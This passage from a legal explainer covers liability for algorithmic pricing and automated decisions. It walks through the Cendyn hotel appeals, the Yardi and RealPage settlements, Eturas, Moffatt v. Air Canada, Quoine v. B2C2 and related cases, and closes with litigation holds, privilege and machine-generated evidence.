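Courts have given little weight to the fact that a person could have overruled the software. Uber lost in Amsterdam even though two people had signed off, and judges in competition cases have likewise asked what people knew, what they agreed to and how freely they could refuse. Many of the American rulings come from an early stage, when the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a breach of the law. A business that loses at this stage can still win the case, but it has to open its records to the other side.

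### Two appeals about one pricing program

The software company Cendyn licenses its GuestRev program to hotels. Each hotel supplies its room prices and bookings, and the program recommends new prices at least once a day. A hotel can put the program on "autopilot", which sends the prices straight to its booking system. Only staff with override permission can charge a different price. Cendyn advertised that hotels accepted 90% of the program's recommendations.

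Guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued Cendyn and the hotels under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On appeal, the Las Vegas guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software, and argued instead that the hotels' separate licences for the software had together raised prices. The appeals court rejected that argument in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). Judge Carlos Bea, who wrote the opinion, compared the software to a research firm that tells several hotels that gamblers like to sleep late. The hotels might all start charging for late check-out, but they would still compete for guests.

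The Atlantic City guests did allege an agreement among rivals. In what lawyers call a "hub-and-spoke" scheme, the software company is the hub, the hotels are the spokes, and an agreement between the hotels is the rim. The trial judge found no rim and dismissed the case, partly because the hotels kept the final say over their prices. The Third Circuit reversed that decision on 29 July in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026). According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), no federal appeals court had previously let an algorithmic price-fixing claim past the dismissal stage.

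| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Ninth Circuit, August 2025 | Third Circuit, July 2026 |
| Alleged acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement between hotels | Guests dropped the claim | Guests' main claim |
| Rivals' confidential data | No allegation that Cendyn pooled it | Cendyn allegedly used it to set each hotel's prices |
| Freedom to reject a price | The licence did not limit how hotels priced their rooms | No defence if the hotels had agreed to follow the prices |
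| Result | Dismissed | Reinstated |
| Status | Over: the Supreme Court declined to hear it in April 2026 | Back with the trial court |

The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. Bea wrote that freedom to reject the recommendations would not protect hotels that had all agreed to follow them, and that his analysis might change if Cendyn had shared confidential data. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* also identifies the alleged pooling of data as a significant difference between the cases. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Las Vegas guests' case before the Atlantic City ruling, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reported. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, think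 the later ruling could lead to Supreme Court review.

### What a 90% acceptance rate shows

The courts drew different conclusions from the 90% acceptance rate. Bea thought a hotel might accept most recommendations because it trusts them or because accepting is easy. The Third Circuit held that the rate supports an inference that the hotels had agreed to follow the software, but added that a claim might well fail if hotels routinely departed from the recommendations.

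How much the figure matters depends on how often independent hotels accept such advice. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the hotels colluded, and that 80% of colluding groups would have an acceptance rate this high. The figure should raise their estimate of the chance of collusion to only 25% if 60% of independent groups would also have a rate this high, but to 67% if just 10% would.

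Nobody has good data on this, but businesses can clearly accept most recommended prices without colluding. When the hotel managers in Garcia and colleagues' study changed a price, they usually copied the recommended one, apparently because copying was easy. An acceptance rate is therefore as ambiguous in court as an override rate is inside a business.

The Atlantic City guests also alleged that Cendyn reserved overrides for "need and extreme circumstances" and scored each hotel on how often it used them. If so, the hotels' managers had the authority to reject a price but good reasons not to. The guests cited a former Cendyn executive who had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" on price.

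The guests argued that casino-hotels used to sell rooms cheaply because people who stay there gamble. In 2017, gambling brought in about 72% of the industry's revenue in Atlantic City and rooms only 11%, so an empty room could cost a hotel much more than the room rate. Yet between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy allegedly fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. The guests argued that a hotel acting alone would have cut its prices to fill the rooms.

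The court said it could think of no explanation for this except collusion, which is a rather strong conclusion. By 2019 gambling's share of revenue had fallen to about 55% and the rooms' share had risen to 19%. The hotels may have decided that rooms could make money too, although higher room prices would themselves have changed those shares. The hotels also adopted the software over 14 years, which makes it less likely that they conspired to adopt it. The court replied that the alleged collusion lay in how they later used the software, not in when each bought it.

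The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, asked whether petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet formula would also be breaking the law. The judges accepted the warning but said a spreadsheet is different because it does not collect rivals' secrets and turn them into prices. They borrowed a test from a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who asked whether it would be all right for "a guy named Bob" to gather every competitor's confidential plans and tell them all what to charge.

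### The Yardi cases

Tenants brought similar claims against Yardi, whose software recommends rents. In *Duffy v. Yardi*, the US government told a federal court in Seattle that landlords can fix prices illegally even if they keep some discretion over each rent. In December 2024 the judge let the tenants' claims proceed. He considered it plausible that the landlords had accepted an invitation from Yardi to act together when they signed up and supplied their data.

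*Mach v. Yardi*, in a California state court, got far enough for the parties to examine how the software worked. In October 2025 the judge ruled for Yardi without a trial because the tenants could not show that the software used other landlords' confidential data to recommend rents. This gave Yardi a much more complete defense than evidence that landlords often rejected the recommendations would have.

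If the kitchen shop's vendor can prove that it keeps each customer's data separate, the shop has a strong defence even if its manager accepts nearly every price. If the vendor pools the data, the manager's occasional overrides will help only a little.

### What RealPage agreed to change

In August 2024, the US government sued RealPage, whose software also recommends rents, and later added several large landlords to the case. RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting anything. A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

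The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) would bar RealPage from using other owners' non-public data when its software recommends a rent, with a narrow exception for buildings with little history of their own. RealPage would be allowed to train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from current leases. The models would not be allowed to identify patterns in areas smaller than a state.

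The terms on human control let the software accept its own rent recommendations without a person's approval, but only within limits that each landlord has set for itself, including a maximum increase and decrease. If a landlord set both at 3%, the software could raise a $2,000 rent to $2,060 by itself, but a person would have to approve a rise to $2,100. A separate limit on daily changes must be the same for increases and decreases, so the software cannot raise rents by up to 5% a day while allowing cuts of only 1%.

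RealPage also may not offer a product that "prohibits, disincentivizes, or impedes in any way" a landlord's power to reject a price. It may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations, or reward its own employees for persuading landlords to accept them. Landlords may still keep a record of why they rejected a price. These terms would rule out the override scores that the Atlantic City guests alleged, and other vendors could adopt the same terms voluntarily.

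A monitor chosen by the government and paid by RealPage will check compliance for three years, with a possible 18-month extension. The monitor can interview staff, inspect the code and study how RealPage trains its models. Each year, RealPage must also train everyone who develops, sells or advises on the software, and its chief lawyer must certify compliance under penalty of perjury. That penalty gives the lawyer a stronger incentive to make sure the certificate is accurate than Knight Capital's chief executive seems to have had.

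It is uncertain whether the settlement will restore competition. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) supports the settlement's goals but questions whether its terms will achieve them. One gap is that a landlord may still accept every recommendation, and models trained on rivals' old rents may still learn something from them.

Firms that used the software have also settled. Greystar, which manages over 820,000 rental units, agreed that from April 2026 it would stop using pricing software that relies on non-public data, Courthouse News reported. It also agreed to pay nine states $7 million. LivCor, another landlord, settled with nine states for the same amount, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). The Justice Department proposed settlements with Willow Bridge in July 2026 and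 Pinnacle in September. Tenants' own claims are before a court in Tennessee, and Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* describes a possible settlement.

### When silence counts as taking part

European law can hold a firm liable for a shared restriction that it never expressly accepted. The leading case, *Eturas*, concerned a Lithuanian online booking system that many travel agencies used. In August 2009 its administrator messaged the agencies through the system to announce a 3% cap on online discounts. It then changed the software so that an agency could give a bigger discount only by taking extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority fined the administrator and 30 agencies, some of which said they had never read the message.

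In January 2016 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a court may not presume that an agency knew of the cap just because the administrator had sent the message. Other objective and consistent evidence could support that presumption if the agency had a fair chance to rebut it, for example by showing that it had not opened the message. But an agency that knew of the cap and did nothing could be presumed to have joined in.

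Such an agency could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself from the cap or reporting it to the authorities. Since the agencies did not know who else had received the message, a clear objection to the administrator could be enough. An agency could also show that it had systematically given discounts above the cap. The case then returned to the Lithuanian court, which had to decide what each agency had known. British courts still normally follow EU competition rulings from before Brexit.

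The power to override therefore helped an agency only if the agency used it consistently. Suppose the kitchen shop's vendor announces that from Monday its software will limit discounts to 10% for every business that uses it. The shop's pricing manager should object in writing, keep a copy and go on giving larger discounts where they make sense for the shop. If she finds the message odd but says nothing, the log showing that she opened it becomes evidence against her employer.

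No court seems to have ruled on a case in which only an AI agent read the message. The shop could argue that no person knew of the cap, but a court might not accept that argument if the shop had put the agent in charge of the inbox. It is therefore safer to have the agent pass any message about rivals' prices or discounts to a person.

### Who answers for an autonomous system's mistakes?

Air Canada denied responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket. But the airline did not give the reduction after travel, as another page on the website explained, and it refused to refund him.

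In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied liability for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also held that Moffatt could not be expected to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him C$812, including interest and fees.

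The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple, and the CMA takes the same view of AI agents. The result would have been the same if an employee had approved the chatbot's answer, but an employee who checked its answers against the airline's policy might have prevented the dispute.

A harder problem arises when two programs make a contract at an absurd price. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and its own software supplied many of the orders there. In April 2017 its staff changed some passwords but did not update that software, which stopped working properly. With few orders left on the exchange, a trading program run by another firm, B2C2, fell back on an emergency price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, a different cryptocurrency, when the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. The exchange's software then forced other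 customers to buy from B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate, and B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine's staff found out the next day and reversed the trades.

B2C2 sued, and in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020) Singapore's highest court held by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract. Quoine had argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. Because a program has no knowledge of its own, the majority considered its programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote it until the trades. He had set the emergency price to protect his firm if market data failed. The majority found that he had not expected other people to trade at that price by mistake and had not tried to exploit them. The court left the amount of damages for a later hearing.

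Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked how an honest trader would have reacted on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. His approach gives more weight to the people who discover an error afterwards, so it would suit software that no one watches at night. But it makes trades less certain, since either side might later ask a court to undo a trade because it regrets the price.

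The majority's approach works best for programs that do exactly what someone wrote. An AI agent may choose a price that no programmer considered, and a court would then have to decide whether to examine the knowledge of the developer, the manager who wrote the prompt or someone else. Suppose a customer's shopping agent orders 50 of the kitchen shop's £180 mixers at a mistaken £80. English law does not let a buyer enforce a price he knows is a mistake, but the customer may not have seen the price, and £80 could pass for a clearance offer. The shop would be safer if its terms said that no contract exists until it dispatches the goods, because it could then cancel without proving what anybody knew.

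### When a company promised that people would decide

Courts still seem to have issued few rulings about AI agents in the strict sense. Two American cases about older software deal with what happens when the people who supposedly make decisions do not actually make them. Agents will raise this question more often.

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, families of elderly patients claimed that the insurer had let nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, replace its doctors. They alleged that the company pressed employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the estimate. UnitedHealth denies that the program decides who gets care. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let the breach of contract claims proceed, because the insurer had told customers in its insurance documents that clinical staff and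 doctors would make the decisions.

A promise of human oversight can hurt a business that doesn't keep it. If UnitedHealth's documents had not mentioned who would decide, the families would have had a weaker claim. A lender that tells applicants "an experienced underwriter reviews every refusal" should therefore check that this is true, and change the sentence if it isn't.

*Mobley v. Workday* is a lawsuit against the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and claims that the tools discriminated by race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, and a time stamp like that can undermine the claim that a recruiter considered the application. In July 2024 a federal judge in California found it plausible that employers had delegated part of the decision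 to Workday, which could make it liable as their agent. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

### Investors and directors

Investors may sue if a company misleads them about its software or the people who control it. Zillow, an American property website, used an algorithm to buy houses for resale. It closed that business in November 2021, after writing down the value of its houses by $304 million in one quarter, and its share price fell sharply.

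The investors claim Zillow had started buying more houses under an internal plan called Project Ketchup. They allege the company added to the algorithm's prices and stopped its pricing staff from questioning the prices, while executives told the market its pricing technology was improving. In December 2022 a federal judge in Seattle let much of the case proceed, and in August 2024 he allowed the investors to sue as a group. Neither ruling established that the allegations were true.

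If the allegations are true, Zillow's managers could raise the algorithm's offers, but the specialists who might have lowered them no longer had a say. Describing such a system as "Our experts can adjust the algorithm's prices" would be accurate but misleading. A company that reports on its oversight to investors should explain who can change a price, in which direction and how often they do.

Directors can also be personally liable, although this is rare. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the courts have developed a duty of oversight from the 1996 case *Caremark*. Directors breach it if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. The plaintiff must show bad faith, not just carelessness. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a claim proceed against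 directors of an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The board had no committee or regular process for food safety. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty to senior officers.

The duty mainly concerns breaches of the law and threats to safety, not bad business decisions. If a pricing agent loses money on mixers, shareholders will find it hard to hold the directors liable. They would have a better case if the agent had fixed prices illegally and the directors had never asked for a report on it. Their case might be strongest if the directors had read that reviewers caught only 2 of 20 planted errors, had received complaints about unlawful prices, and had done nothing. Delaware's courts do not appear to have ruled on such a case yet.

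### How a log becomes evidence

A company that expects to be sued has to stop deleting relevant records. Suppose the kitchen shop's software erases its logs after 90 days, and on day 60 the shop receives a lawyer's letter about a false discount. The owner needs to turn off the deletion that day. He should also save the agent's prompts and settings, and ask the vendor in writing to keep its own copies and the version of the model in use.

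In American federal courts, a party that loses electronic records because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them may have to make up for the harm to its opponent. If it meant to deprive the opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against that party. Google had let employees choose whether to save internal chats that were otherwise deleted after a day. When the games company Epic sued over Google's app store, the judge told the jury in 2023 that it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, which lost the case.

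A court can also override a vendor's deletion schedule. In May 2025 a New York judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, because newspapers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The order ended that September. In January 2026 another judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with the users' identities removed. An AI company's customers therefore can't be sure that their prompts will be deleted on schedule.

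The other side can then ask to see what the company kept. In the United States, this happens after a case survives the first attempt to dismiss it. The Atlantic City guests can now seek the records behind the 90% figure, because the Third Circuit held that they could not be expected to explain how secret software works before they had seen any of it. Human oversight will help the hotels if the logs show that managers compared each price with their own bookings and rejected bad ones, but logs of managers approving a whole month's prices in four seconds would help the guests.

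In England's main business courts, a company must disclose documents that it knows will harm its case, even if nobody asks for them. It therefore cannot disclose only the records from days when its supervisors worked well.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer to seek or give legal advice, and often documents prepared for a lawsuit. It does not cover a routine log, even if the log is sent to a lawyer. Protection is less certain for incident reports. After a data breach in 2019, the American bank Capital One had its lawyers commission a report from a security company that already worked for the bank. A court ordered Capital One to hand the report over because the bank would have obtained much the same report for business reasons anyway. A firm that wants privileged advice after an incident should keep its ordinary technical review separate from the work its lawyers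 request. In the European Commission's competition investigations, privilege does not cover advice from a company's in-house lawyers.

Asking a chatbot for legal advice is riskier still. In *United States v. Heppner*, in February 2026, a judge in New York ruled that a defendant could not withhold documents about his defence that he had created with Anthropic's Claude, even though he later gave them to his lawyers. The judge ruled this way because Claude is not a lawyer, its terms did not promise confidentiality and his lawyers had not told him to use it. If a pricing manager asks a chatbot "Did we just break competition law?", the company may have to hand over the exchange in a lawsuit.

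Finally, a court has to decide whether it can rely on what a machine produced. This is fairly simple for a log entry that records a price change at 09:02, because in American federal courts a qualified person can usually certify that the system records such events accurately. An AI's conclusions are harder to assess. If the shop asked a model to estimate what its mixers would have cost under normal competition, the answer would resemble an economist's opinion, but nobody could cross-examine the model.

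Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require judges to apply the tests for expert testimony to some machine-generated evidence. It would apply when a party offers the evidence without an expert witness and the same evidence from a person would count as expert testimony. The evidence would have to help the court, be based on enough data, and come from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. The rule would not cover simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. The rule is not in force, and under the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

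Even without the rule, a shop that relies on an AI's analysis should expect a judge to ask how often the AI is wrong. English courts have traditionally presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. That presumption contributed to the wrongful convictions of hundreds of Post Office branch managers, whose accounting software showed shortfalls that did not exist. An opponent who knows that history will ask for the error reports as well as the log.
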